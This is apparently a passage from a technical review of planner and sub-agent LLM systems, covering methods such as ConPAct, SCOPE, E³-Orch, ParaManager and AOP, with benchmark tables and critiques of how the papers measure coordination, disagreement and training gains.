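Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6-sol to classify the failed attempts by cause. It found conflicting readings of the board in 85.0% of them and an actor that didn't pursue its sub-goal in 31.1%, with some attempts in both groups. It attributed only 8.4% to weak planning or execution. The forms disagreed at least once in 82.9% of the attempts in which the actor followed every sub-goal, so following sub-goals is a poor sign that the two models interpret the task the same way.

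The 85.0% figure for failed attempts is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the same figure for successful ones. An attempt counts if it contains even one disagreement, and a long attempt has many handoffs where one could occur. Two copies of Claude Opus 5 disagreed at 26.5% of handoffs and still solved 86.3% of levels. If their disagreements were independent, an attempt with five handoffs would have a 79% chance of containing at least one.

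Weaker models also account for most of the failures behind the 85.0% figure. Weighting each pair's results by its number of failures reproduces that figure, and about two thirds of the failures come from eight pairs of Qwen models. In the three pairs with GPT-5.6-sol as planner, 73% to 87% of failures involved a mismatch, but 42% to 63% involved an actor that departed from its sub-goal. For these stronger models, such departures were a much larger part of the problem than the 85.0% suggests.

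### Pictures and random variation

Some of the disagreement comes from misreading images. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a text description of the board instead of the screenshot.

| Planner → actor | Mismatch, images | Mismatch, text | Success, images | Success, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 → Claude Opus 5 | 26.5% | 9.6% | 86.3% | 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 → Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.0% | 11.6% | 33.2% | 72.1% |
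| GPT-5.6-sol → GPT-5.6-sol | 41.6% | 2.5% | 71.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol → GPT-5.6-terra | 61.9% | 9.4% | 47.2% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K3 → Kimi K3 | 44.0% | 41.2% | 23.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B → Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.6% | 92.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Mismatch persisted in every pair, so vision can't be the only cause, but most of it disappeared for the Claude and GPT pairs. A planner that coordinates web searches or database lookups works mainly with text, so the lower figures are probably more relevant to it. The table also shows that mismatch rises when a weaker actor replaces a copy of the planner. When Opus 5 was paired with Sonnet 5 and given images, Opus 5 filled in the whole form correctly 87.6% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 37.5% of the time. Much of their disagreement came from Sonnet 5 misreading the board.

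A model can also give different answers to the same question. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that GPT-4o changed its answer to 37% of questions from one exam set after reflecting without seeing another model's opinion. To measure this variation, Li and colleagues took 300 fixed boards and had the same model fill in the form eight times as planner and eight times as actor. With images, two forms from Opus 5 in the same role differed 27% of the time on average, and forms from different roles differed 50.3% of the time. For GPT-5.6-sol the figures were 38% and 46.4%, so most of its apparent disagreement with the other role was random variation. With text, the difference between roles added only about three percentage points for either model.

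With images, the excess was statistically above zero for all eight models tested. That is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the planner fills in the form in the *i*th possible way with probability *p*_i, and the actor does so with probability *q*_i. On any one board, the expected excess is

cross-role disagreement − average same-role disagreement = ½ Σ (*p*_i − *q*_i)²

A sum of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if both roles have exactly the same probabilities. The roles have different instructions, and the actor also reads a sub-goal, so some excess is almost guaranteed. Its size therefore matters more than whether there is any. For GPT-5.6-sol, it was about eight points.

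### Giving the models correct facts

Li and colleagues tested whether misreadings affect what an actor does by giving actors sub-goals on 300 Sokoban boards. A search of the possible moves had established whether each sub-goal was feasible or blocked. An actor given a blocked sub-goal should hand control back to the planner. Some actors also received relevant facts about the board from Opus 5, while others received a form with random answers.

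| Actor | Blocked: handed back, no facts | Blocked: handed back, with facts | Feasible: useful first move, no facts | Feasible: random form | Feasible: with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.4% | 94.5% | 69.9% | 77.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.0% | 91.0% | 39.2% | 58.7% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.9% | 84.8% | 48.7% | 41.1% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.0% | 29.2% | 32.2% | 29.2% | 80.9% |

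Without help, even GPT-5.6-sol almost never handed back a blocked sub-goal, so a planner that relied on such an actor to report impossible assignments would hear about almost none of them. Forms filled with random answers did not change this, which suggests that the facts themselves mattered. On feasible sub-goals, however, random answers raised GPT-5.6-terra's rate of useful first moves by almost 20 points. Something besides the facts, perhaps a prompt to look at the board more carefully, therefore accounts for part of the gain on feasible sub-goals.

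This experiment shows that an actor does better when it knows the facts. It doesn't test whether the planner and actor agree, because it doesn't involve the planner's reading of those facts.

Another experiment supplied correct information throughout whole games. For GPT-5.6-sol with GPT-5.6-terra, exact facts from the game software cut mismatch from 61.9% to 7.3% and raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. Using Opus 5's reading of the board instead gave 80.1% success.

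The improvement in success is probably overstated. Li and colleagues present these as Sokoban results, but the figures without added facts, including the 47.2% success rate, are identical to those for Sokoban and MiniGrid combined. In the main experiment, the same pair solved 75.1% of Sokoban attempts and 38.6% of MiniGrid attempts. If the runs with added facts covered only Sokoban, the fair comparison would be a rise from 75.1% to 84.1%, a gain of nine points instead of 37. The combined figure is also puzzling, because the two separate scores would average about 59%.

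Less mismatch also didn't reliably mean more success. When GPT-5.6-sol worked with GPT-5.5, exact facts cut mismatch from 48.4% to 10.4%, but success rose only from 67.8% to 72.2%. With a large Qwen planner and a small Qwen actor, mismatch was lower with exact facts than with Opus 5's reading (20.0% against 34.5%), but success was also slightly lower (32.2% against 35.8%).

### The ConPAct-I procedure

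A working system has no answer key to hand out. Consistent Plan-Act, or ConPAct, uses the contradictions themselves as the signal that something needs checking. The version called ConPAct-I runs while the models are in use and doesn't train either of them:

1. The planner and the actor fill in the form for the current board, each without seeing the other's.
2. A program lists the fields in which both gave definite answers that differ. If there are none, the actor's move goes ahead.
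3. Otherwise the program pauses the game and sends the actor the list, with both answers and a note that either could be wrong. The actor looks again and replies with a new form and, if it wishes, a different move.
4. The planner receives that reply and the same list. It looks again, fills in a new form, and keeps or revises the sub-goal.
5. The program compares the new forms. If every field is definite and matches, the discussion ends. If not, steps 3 and 4 repeat without the list, for at most three rounds in all.
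6. The game resumes with the actor's latest reply.

In the example with the box above the player, the actor checked again, found that moving up would push the box, and withdrew the move. The planner confirmed the new reading, and the actor moved left and then up as instructed.

A weakness of this order is that the planner gives its final reply in each round after the actor has proposed the move that will be carried out. If the planner changes the sub-goal in that reply, the next move may still serve the old one.

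Li and colleagues tested four pairs with a stronger planner and a weaker actor. The table compares them with the planner's model playing alone.

| Planner → actor | Sokoban, uncorrected | Sokoban, ConPAct-I | Sokoban, planner alone | MiniGrid, uncorrected | MiniGrid, ConPAct-I | MiniGrid, planner alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 → Sonnet 5 | 84.2% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 33.1% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
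| GPT-5.6-sol → GPT-5.6-terra | 75.1% | 86.6% | 83.8% | 38.6% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 → Kimi K2.6 | 57.7% | 65.8% | 68.9% | 28.3% | 34.2% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B → Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 15.7% | 22.6% | 13.9% | 13.5% | 22.8% |

ConPAct-I improved on the uncorrected pair in seven of the eight comparisons, often by a wide margin. But the stronger model alone did better than the corrected pair in six of them and tied in one. It also used fewer output tokens, about 3,100 per attempt against 7,200, though some runs had no token records. For these games, a developer could often fix the coordination problem by removing the actor. But when GPT-5.6-sol filled both roles, ConPAct-I scored 92.1% on Sokoban and 62.6% on MiniGrid, against 83.8% and 54.5% for the single model, so a second reading of the same facts can improve results when both roles use a strong model.

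Gains were much smaller on OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 tasks in ordinary desktop software. Its form covers which application is in front, whether a menu or dialog is open, whether the relevant objects are visible and whether the screen shows the task to be complete. Across four models, ConPAct-I raised the rate of full success by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, or fewer than four tasks, over the better of the single model and the uncorrected pair. All four models improved, which is mildly encouraging, but any one of these gains could be chance.

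### Does settling the disagreement explain the gain?

Li and colleagues removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. These are the results for GPT-5.6-sol with GPT-5.6-terra:

| Version | Sokoban success | Disagreements settled | MiniGrid success | Disagreements settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.1% | 0% | 38.6% | 0% |
| Both revise, without the list of conflicts | 83.2% | 90.8% | 45.7% | 87.2% |
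| Only the actor revises | 83.4% | 37.7% | 46.8% | 32.3% |
| Full ConPAct-I | 86.6% | 98.0% | 54.4% | 96.1% |

A disagreement counts as settled if the forms end up matching, whether or not they are right. When only the actor could revise, the models settled far fewer disagreements than when both revised without the list, yet they succeeded about equally often. If success depended on agreement, the success rates should have differed widely. One explanation is that when the planner's form is fixed, the actor can settle a disagreement only by adopting the planner's answers, and GPT-5.6-sol's form was fully correct only about half the time. An actor that kept a correct reading would leave the disagreement unsettled and still make a good move.

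Another control supports the same conclusion. After a conflict, the program redrew both replies up to three times and kept the first pair that agreed. Success was 74.9% on Sokoban and 36.1% on MiniGrid, no better than the 76.1% and 39.4% from filling in the forms without any discussion or correction. The benefit seems to come from looking at the board again with a specific doubt in mind. However, Li and colleagues don't report how often the redrawn replies agreed, so this control may have produced less agreement than ConPAct-I.

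The useful test for a planner whose sub-agent can't change its answers would reverse the actor-only version by letting the planner revise and keeping the actor's form fixed. The study doesn't include this test.

### The trained versions

Two other versions, ConPAct-S and ConPAct-R, fine-tune Qwen models on examples in which a planner and an actor agree or resolve a disagreement. The training text includes the earlier mistaken replies as context, but the models learn to imitate only the corrected ones.

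ConPAct-S's examples come from GPT-5.6-sol playing both roles with ConPAct-I switched on. ConPAct-R starts from recordings of a single model playing. A teacher model keeps the recorded moves but divides each recording into sub-goals, writes the forms and the conversation, and invents misreadings that could explain the poor moves, followed by corrections. As with HTAA's trajectories, the added reasoning could depend on knowledge that the student won't have. To prevent this, GPT-5.6-sol reviews each reply using only what the student could see at that point, and rejects any claim that depends on later observations.

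With Qwen3-VL-32B as both planner and actor, ConPAct-S scored 39.7% on MiniGrid and ConPAct-R scored 33.9%. The best of the other training methods scored 29.1%, and ordinary planner-and-actor training scored 15.8%. With a 32B planner and an 8B actor, both ConPAct versions scored about 28%, against 11.9% for ordinary training. Li and colleagues trained both the planner and the actor in every case, so these results can't show what training the planner alone would achieve.

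Much of the improvement came before any discussion, because the models had mostly become better at reading the board. On Sokoban, ConPAct-R raised the share of fully correct forms by 36.5 to 48.0 points in each role, compared with training that left out the consistency measures. The trained models had to start discussions themselves, without a program to point out the conflicts. The 32B pair discussed 71.6% of its Sokoban disagreements and left only 13.3% of those unresolved. The 8B pair discussed 58.4% and left 62.0% unresolved.

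### Agreement on an error

The planner and actor can fill in matching forms that are both wrong, and the published rates allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. With images, two copies of GPT-5.6-sol agreed at 58.4% of handoffs, while the actor's form was fully correct at 45.4%. If both rates cover the same handoffs, the two copies agreed on a wrong form at 13.0% or more of them, over a fifth of their agreements. By the same calculation, at least 84% of the agreements between two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B were wrong. With text, the GPT models shared almost no errors.

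Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the simplest case, in which two models judge whether a claim is true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

If one model errs on 10% of false claims and the other on 5%, and their errors are independent, both will err on the same claim 0.5% of the time. If the first model also makes every error the second makes, that figure rises to 5%. Comparing the two models' answers can't distinguish these cases, because a shared error looks like ordinary agreement in both.

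Using a model from a different developer as the actor may do little to stop the planner and actor from accepting the same false claims. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which read judgments from the models' internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In a similar test, shared acceptance rose slightly. More accurate models may also help less than their accuracy suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer.

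Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The ConPAct software could run a similar check on the Sokoban forms, but it doesn't. If both forms list two boxes on targets but only one target, both are wrong, and the software could request another look even though the forms match.

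Discussion can create shared errors as well as remove them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this false consensus and attributes it to conformity and to similarity between models. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 open models answered again after being told that several others unanimously disagreed. They gave up a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of factual recall questions. An actor in ConPAct faces only one other model, so the pressure is probably weaker. Still, among the models trained with ConPAct-R, 21% to 35% of the net reduction in disagreement came from forms that matched but were wrong. Li and colleagues report no such breakdown for ConPAct-I, so its 98% settlement rate may include cases where a model abandoned a correct reading.

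A planner should therefore keep the forms from before the discussion. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer medical questions, read a summary of one another's analyses and answer again. When one agent was right and the other two agreed on a wrong answer, it switched to theirs in 59% to 72% of cases. On one set of American exam questions, answers that were unanimous after the discussion were right 81% to 94% of the time if the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% if they had begun with a two-to-one split, and a planner couldn't distinguish the two groups from the final votes.

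### When only the sub-agent has seen the evidence

ConPAct-I has both models look at the evidence again, so both must be able to see it. A planner such as HTAA's receives only the sub-agent's answer and has no observation to recheck. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner in this position. Its sub-agent correctly reported that a novel came out in 2016, but the planner remembered 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Comparing forms would have exposed the conflict, but the planner could only have rechecked its own memory. On facts more recent than the models' training data, the delegated system was right 66% of the time, compared with 75% for a single agent with the same search tool. Telling sub-agents to report failed searches brought only limited gains.

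When two models see different things, their forms can also differ without either being wrong. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, put two simulated robots in different rooms of a house and let them exchange messages. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, messages almost eliminated cases in which both robots chose the same action, but the success rate fell from 70.6% to 52.9%. About two thirds of the objects mentioned in the messages were ones that neither robot had seen. The size of the fall is uncertain because the published rates fit 36 and 27 successes in 51 episodes, not the 80 episodes that the paper reports. The robots needed accurate observations from each other, but without a shared view they could not check what they were told.

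ConPAct-I also requires the actor to follow new instructions, use a new output format and take part in the discussion, although the model's parameters stay frozen. This may be impossible when the sub-agent belongs to another company. Someone has to design a form for every kind of task, and the form can reveal disagreement only about the facts it lists.

*ContextFlow* (2026) uses a separate monitor instead of the form. For each stage of a robot's task, the planner records what evidence would justify moving on. The monitor gathers observations and the sub-agent's status, and the planner compares these with what it recorded. The planner can then continue, ask for clearer evidence, change sub-agents, move to the next stage or repair the unsupported part of the plan. For example, if a robot is still searching for a sink that is already in view, the planner can end the search without a new report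 from the search program.

The monitor needs access to the raw observations. For a sub-agent that checks shops, a program could fill in part of the form, such as how many sources returned a result, from the execution log. A second reader with access to the review would still be needed to decide whether a complaint about a locked door means a lunch break or a closure.

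## Other planners trained around imperfect sub-agents

A planner that receives only its sub-agent's answer can't recheck the evidence as ConPAct's models do, but it can still learn through training what that sub-agent does well. HTAA's planner learned by imitation, with its agent tools frozen to keep their behaviour the same. Three other systems train a planner around frozen sub-agents, and two of them also reward the planner for success. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) trained its planner to play a crafting game, *AOrchestra* to design its own sub-agents, and *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) to plan in stages.

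| System | What the planner sees after delegating | How the planner learns | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | the actual state of the game | imitation, then reward | trained first, then frozen |
| AOrchestra | a result summary, files, errors and a second model's review | imitation | frozen |
| E³-Orch | a summary of the sub-agents' answers | reward | frozen |

### Learning what a weak sub-agent can do

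SCOPE plays TextCraft, a text-only version of Minecraft. To make a birch trapdoor, for example, a player collects two logs, turns each into four planks and uses six of the planks. The player gets a reward only for finishing the final item. The planner, called the manager, sets a sub-goal such as "eight birch planks". The sub-agent, called the employee, then acts until it reaches the sub-goal or runs out of steps.

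The planner sees the actual inventory, so the sub-agent cannot misreport its work. Dayan and Hinton's feudal managers had a similar advantage. The planner still has to learn which sub-goals this sub-agent can reach.

A language model helps only once, at the start. It reads 50 example games and writes two short programs, one that splits a game into sub-goals and one that checks whether a player has reached them. Lu and colleagues first train the sub-agent and freeze it. The planner learns to imitate the sub-goals from the example games, then practises in a simulation that contains the frozen sub-agent. After each batch of practice games, it trains on its own successful ones by minimising

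−Σ *w* · log π(*g̃* | *s*, *g*, *I*)

Here π is the planner's policy, *g̃* is a sub-goal it chose, *s* is the inventory at that point, *g* is the final item and *I* is the list of recipes. Each sub-goal in a successful game has weight *w* = 1/*l*, where *l* is the number of sub-goals in that game, which favours short games. Sub-goals in failed games have weight zero. If the sub-agent keeps failing at some sub-goal, that sub-goal rarely appears in a successful game, so the planner gradually stops choosing it.

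The finished system made the required item in 58% of games when trained with hand-designed sub-goals and in 56% when trained with the language model's sub-goals. When the sub-agent followed a fixed list of hand-designed sub-goals, all of them achievable, it succeeded in only 24%. Failures compound over a fixed list, so a sub-agent that reached 70% of its sub-goals would complete a list of four 24% of the time.

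The rise from 24% to 58% isn't all due to the reward. The results table lists the weaker version as SCOPE without the planner's reinforcement learning, but according to the text it had no planner. Even a planner trained only by imitation could look at the inventory after a failure and choose a new sub-goal. Lu and colleagues report that success rose steadily during reinforcement learning, so the reward probably helped, but they give no score for the planner before that stage.

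The simulation also restores the inventory to what it was before the attempt whenever the sub-agent misses a sub-goal. In the game, a failed attempt can leave unwanted items behind, and Lu and colleagues found that the sub-agent makes most of its mistakes when it starts from an unfamiliar inventory. The planner therefore gets little practice with the situations in which its sub-agent is least reliable.

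Practice did not make up for bad initial sub-goals. When Lu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the item names in the sub-goals with wrong ones, success fell to 9%, compared with 28% for an agent that pursued the final item without any sub-goals. A planner that learns only from successful attempts has few examples to learn from when it almost never succeeds.

### Training a planner to write better assignments

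AOrchestra's planner can only delegate or finish. Each time it delegates, it specifies a new sub-agent's instruction, context, tools and model. The sub-agent returns a summary, any files or references it produced, and any error messages. A separate summariser then adds its review of the work.

In one task, the planner had to find how many figures in a museum's set of twelve zodiac animals have a visible hand. It began with the wrong catalogue numbers, but ruled them out in its next instruction after a sub-agent reported that they belonged to unrelated works. The fifth sub-agent ran out of time, but it returned what it had found instead of just reporting failure, so the planner could tell the next sub-agent that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves. The planner eventually gave the right answer, 11.

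The context a planner passes to its sub-agents also affects accuracy. On 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that call for web searches and file handling, *AOrchestra* reports 96% accuracy when the planner selected the context, 86% when it passed on none and 84% when it passed on everything. However, the scores for each difficulty level add up to 46, 42 and 42 correct answers (92%, 84% and 84%), so selecting the context gained about four questions.

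Qwen3-8B learned to plan purely by imitating the decisions Gemini 3 Flash made as planner in 2,000 trajectories. The table compares planners on all 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, with Gemini 3 Flash as the sub-agent each time.

| Planner | Correct | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 56.97% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68.48% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt only | 80.00% | $0.79 |

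Training the small model raised its score by 19 questions. Replacing it with the stronger model, without training, raised the score by 38 and cost only 11 cents more per task than the trained planner. The small model also made 56% more attempts after training, so some of its gain may come from the extra attempts rather than better assignments. A comparison with equal numbers of attempts would help separate the two effects.

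A developer can also improve the planner's prompt automatically, which suits commercial planners whose parameters the developer can't change. In one version, the planner could choose among several models for its sub-agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the planner's trajectories and rewrote its instructions over five rounds. Accuracy rose from 72.12% to 75.15%, a difference of only five questions that could be chance. The average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57.

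### The reward in E³-Orch

E³-Orch's planner sets an intermediate goal, called a milestone, divides it into steps, and assigns each step to a sub-agent. Independent steps run in parallel. Another model call summarises the results, and the planner uses that summary to choose the next milestone or finish.

Liu and colleagues test whether a decision was good by keeping everything that happened before it and trying alternatives from that point. Each training problem starts with two complete attempts and can branch into up to 16 more. Success fell by 3.5 to 4.2 percentage points when the planner trained on separate attempts instead of alternatives from the same starting point.

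Three rewards guide the planner. The main one depends on how often a decision leads to a correct final answer. If *k* of the *n* attempts that continue from a decision succeed, the reward is

*R* = P(ψ₁ > ψ₀), where ψ₁ ~ Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1) and ψ₀ ~ Beta(1, *n* + 1)

The first Beta distribution describes the plausible success rates for this decision, given its results. The second does the same for a decision that failed all *n* times. The reward is the probability that the actual decision has a higher success rate than the one that always failed. One success in one attempt gives a reward of 0.83, while four in four gives 0.996, so the reward accounts for the amount of evidence. A simple average would give 1 in both cases, and using it instead lowered performance by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

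With four attempts, the rewards for zero to four successes are 0.50, 0.78, 0.92, 0.98 and 0.996. A plan that works half the time therefore gets nearly the same reward as one that always works, so the planner has little reason to replace a passable sub-agent with a reliable one.

The other two rewards, each with a tenth of the weight, favour cheaper decisions and plans that the software can execute. Removing the reward for executable plans reduced the share of plans that ran successfully from 95.4% to 60.4%.

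### Do explicit failure messages help?

E³-Orch prompts each sub-agent to put its answer in a box and add nothing after it. A sub-agent that can't finish should write "FAILED" in the box and give the reason. For example, a sub-agent checking whether a shop is open could report that the phone service was down, and the planner could then try something else. But this covers only failures that the sub-agent notices. If it relies on an outdated website that lists the shop as open, it will put "open" in the box instead of reporting a failure.

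The planner may not see the failure message either. The summary prompt contains instructions to omit errors unless they "materially affect the answer", and to use whatever information is available when a step fails. If the phone call fails but the website lists opening hours, the summary could report only that the shop is open. Liu and colleagues don't compare the system with and without failure messages, so we can't tell from their results whether the messages help the planner replan.

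*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a different setting, in which a language model plans for machines with several components and a separate tool tries to turn each plan into a working controller. The full system, which gives the planner informative feedback about failures, succeeded in 76.4% to 87.9% of tasks, depending on the model. It did better than a version with simpler feedback, and a version that couldn't replan did worst. Reasons for failure therefore seem useful to a planner, at least when they come from a tool that has tested the plan. A sub-agent's own explanation may be less reliable.

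Software can report some failures without relying on the sub-agent. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, built a planner called ParaManager whose software labels every result as successful, badly formatted, failed or timed out. The training data includes trajectories in which the planner recovers from such errors. The labels are trustworthy, but "successful" means only that the call ran, so a call that returns a false answer can also get that label.

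### Imitation compared with reward

ParaManager offers the clearest comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning, because the same planner used the same frozen sub-agents after each stage. It averaged 63.43% on eight benchmarks after imitation and 70.48% after reinforcement learning. The imitation score was lower than the 64.82% that GPT-OSS-20B, one of the sub-agents' models, scored when it used tools by itself. On one coding benchmark, the planner scored 30.80% after imitation, below the 37.15% its base model scored with tools before either stage. Reinforcement learning raised this to 39.45%, although both stages used only maths problems.

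Training with reward alone didn't work for ParaManager. The untrained planner often wrote calls that the software couldn't run, so it rarely earned a reward, and it increasingly answered questions by itself. Yuan and colleagues therefore taught it the format by imitation first. E³-Orch used reinforcement learning from the start, and its separate reward for executable plans probably taught the format instead.

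A reward for final success can teach a planner which sub-agents suit which work. During E³-Orch's training, the share of calls to the cheaper of its two sub-agents rose from 59% to 75% on a set of maths problems and fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. In the published configuration, both sub-agents use the same model, but the cheaper one has a context window half as long. The longer window makes sense for household tasks, which involve many steps.

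ParaManager's choices are harder to interpret. Before training, it sent most of its work to GPT-OSS-20B, but afterwards it split its calls almost equally among its three models. Yuan and colleagues see this as a sign that the planner uses the models' different strengths, but random choice would produce the same split.

Planners are hard to train partly because they make many decisions before they receive a reward. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) notes that a sub-agent may take dozens of steps before it reports anything, and the final reward comes later still. If the task fails, the planner may have divided it badly or assigned a part to the wrong sub-agent. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, separate these causes by keeping the division of the task fixed and trying several ways of carrying it out. This raised their planner's average score from 49.6 to 51.9.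 *COLLATOR* (2026) goes further and compares two plans that differ in a single field.

### The error that a reward can't reveal

These methods show which of the planner's decisions tend to work. They don't show whether a particular answer is true.

Suppose 80% of the shops that a sub-agent calls open are open. A correct decision earns a reward of 1, and a phone call always settles the question but subtracts 0.1. A planner that accepts every report averages 0.80 and one that always phones averages 0.90, so a planner trained on this reward learns to phone. If a call subtracts 0.3 instead, always phoning averages 0.70 and the planner learns to accept the reports. A planner trained by imitation on trajectories built from known answers, as HTAA's was, might accept 80% of the reports and phone about the rest. It would average 0.82 when a call subtracts 0.1, below the 0.90 from always phoning, and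 0.78 when a call subtracts 0.3, below the 0.80 from always accepting.

Training on reward therefore has an advantage over imitation. But if the reports on open and closed shops read the same and calls are expensive, even the best-trained planner will misjudge one shop in five.

The reward can also reinforce a mistake. If a planner accepts a false report but still reaches the right final answer, perhaps because another sub-agent supplied better evidence, training makes the planner slightly more likely to accept similar reports in the future.

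### Replacing sub-agents after training

Frozen sub-agents limit what a trained planner can achieve. Zhang notes this limit in Puppeteer, an earlier planner that learns which sub-agent should act next. Developers will therefore want to replace frozen sub-agents with better ones, and several of these papers report tests of the effects of doing so.

E³-Orch is a planner trained with Qwen2.5-7B sub-agents. When Liu and colleagues replaced the sub-agents with GPT-5-mini and left the planner unchanged, its GAIA score rose from 20.5% to 45.7%. Most of that rise came from the better model, since a single agent's score rose from 3.1% to 29.1% with the same change. But E³-Orch still outperformed the other planners they tested. It also worked with a third, larger sub-agent, which raised its GAIA score from 20.5% to 23.1%. MasRouter, a system that learns to assign models to roles, lost 7.8 to 9.0 points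 on average when the available sub-agents changed.

ParaManager also worked with three larger models that it had never used in training. It averaged 86.52% on four sets of maths problems, but one of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 84.93% by answering each question several times and taking a majority vote. ParaManager's lead over the best such vote therefore shrank from about 4.3 points with the original models to 1.6.

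Wu and Lu's planner is not told which models its sub-agents are, because a separate program chooses them. With four new models, its average score fell only from 51.5 to 50.2. The score of Conductor, which learns to choose specific models as part of its planning, fell from 44.0 to 40.9. But the new models were slightly stronger, and the score of a simple system that ran all available models independently rose from 46.0 to 47.5. The lead of Wu and Lu's planner over that system therefore fell by about half, from 5.5 points to 2.7.

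There is less evidence for the other two systems. *AOrchestra* tested different kinds of sub-agent only with an untrained planner. SCOPE did better as its sub-agent improved, but Lu and colleagues tested only earlier versions of the same sub-agent.

Most of these planners received an updated description of their new sub-agents. E³-Orch's switch to GPT-5-mini may be an exception, because its planner receives only anonymous names with rankings for ability and cost. Those rankings could have stayed the same while both sub-agents improved. A planner would have more difficulty with a sub-agent that became less reliable, or stopped reporting its uncertainty, while its description stayed the same. Liu and colleagues assume that the descriptions are accurate and stable, and leave inaccurate or changing ones to future work.

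## Assigning sub-tasks by predicted ability and testing the results: AOP and VeriMAP

A system can allow for weak sub-agents without training the planner, either by predicting how well a sub-agent will handle a sub-task before calling it or by testing its answer afterwards. *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach with a method called AOP. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second with VeriMAP, in which the planner writes tests for each answer. Neither method changes the sub-agents.

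### How AOP builds a plan

AOP's planner splits a question into sub-tasks and picks a sub-agent for each. A good plan has to meet three conditions:

- **Solvability:** a single sub-agent can fully resolve each sub-task.
- **Completeness:** the sub-tasks together contain all the necessary information from the question.
- **Non-redundancy:** no sub-task is irrelevant or repeats another.

Completeness matters because a sub-agent sees only its own sub-task and some earlier results. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to work out how many 300-passenger planes are needed to carry 1% of New York's population. If the last sub-task is to calculate the number of planes but its description leaves out their capacity, the sub-agent has to guess it.

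The procedure has five steps:

1. The planner reads the question and a one-line description of each sub-agent, then writes a plan with an order for the sub-tasks.
2. A detector, which is a language model with its own prompt, compares the plan with the question and points out missing or repeated parts.
3. A small network called the reward model predicts a score from 0 to 8 for each pairing of sub-task and sub-agent. A score of 5 or more is high enough to go ahead. Otherwise the network scores every sub-agent on that sub-task.
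4. If even the best score is 1 or less, the planner replaces the sub-task. If it lies in between, the system searches a record of "representative works", which are sub-tasks that each sub-agent has handled well. If it finds a similar one, the planner rewords the new sub-task to match. If not, the planner splits the sub-task further.
5. The sub-agents do the work and the planner combines their answers. Sub-tasks from solved questions can then join the record.

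The reward model is much cheaper than trying every sub-agent. Three sub-tasks and four sub-agents would need 12 trial calls, while the network needs only the text of the sub-task *q* and the description *d* of the sub-agent. To train it, Li and colleagues ran sub-agents on many sub-tasks and had a language model grade the answers for correctness, relevance and completeness. They combined the grades into a score *s*, in which 5 or more requires full marks for correctness. The network *M* then learned to minimise the average of

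(*s* − *M*(*q*, *d*))²

In another example, the question is how much tin would lower the melting point of 100 kg of copper to 800 °C. The planner's first sub-task is to find the melting points of tin and copper. A search sub-agent returns 1,083 °C for copper and nothing for tin, because the search covers both metals. AOP is meant to predict this failure and split the sub-task in two. The separate searches return 232 °C for tin and 1,083 °C for copper.

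Both results are correct, but they don't answer the question. An alloy's melting point isn't a weighted average of its metals' melting points, so the planner also needs data on tin-copper alloys. The paper's example of redundancy apparently treats a search for that data as the unnecessary step. A detector that also assumed a weighted average would remove the only sub-task that could correct the assumption.

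### Where AOP's gains come from

Li and colleagues tested AOP on the 292 test questions of Husky-QA, which combine looking up facts with arithmetic. GPT-4o was both the planner and all four sub-agents, which specialised in code, maths, search and common sense. The token and time figures below are per-question averages calculated from the paper's totals.

| System | Correct | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
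|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 33.3% | about 400 | 7 |
| Planner choosing from descriptions only | 30.0% | 2,700 | 18 |
| Planner asking every sub-agent | 35.2% | 12,900 | 79 |
| ReAct (alternates reasoning and calls) | 37.6% | 9,100 | 39 |
| HUSKY (trained to choose each next step) | 39.6% | 3,400 | 36 |
| AOP | 43.7% | 5,100 | 41 |
| AOP without the detector | 36.6% | 4,600 | 33 |
| AOP without the reward model | 38.7% | 5,300 | 40 |
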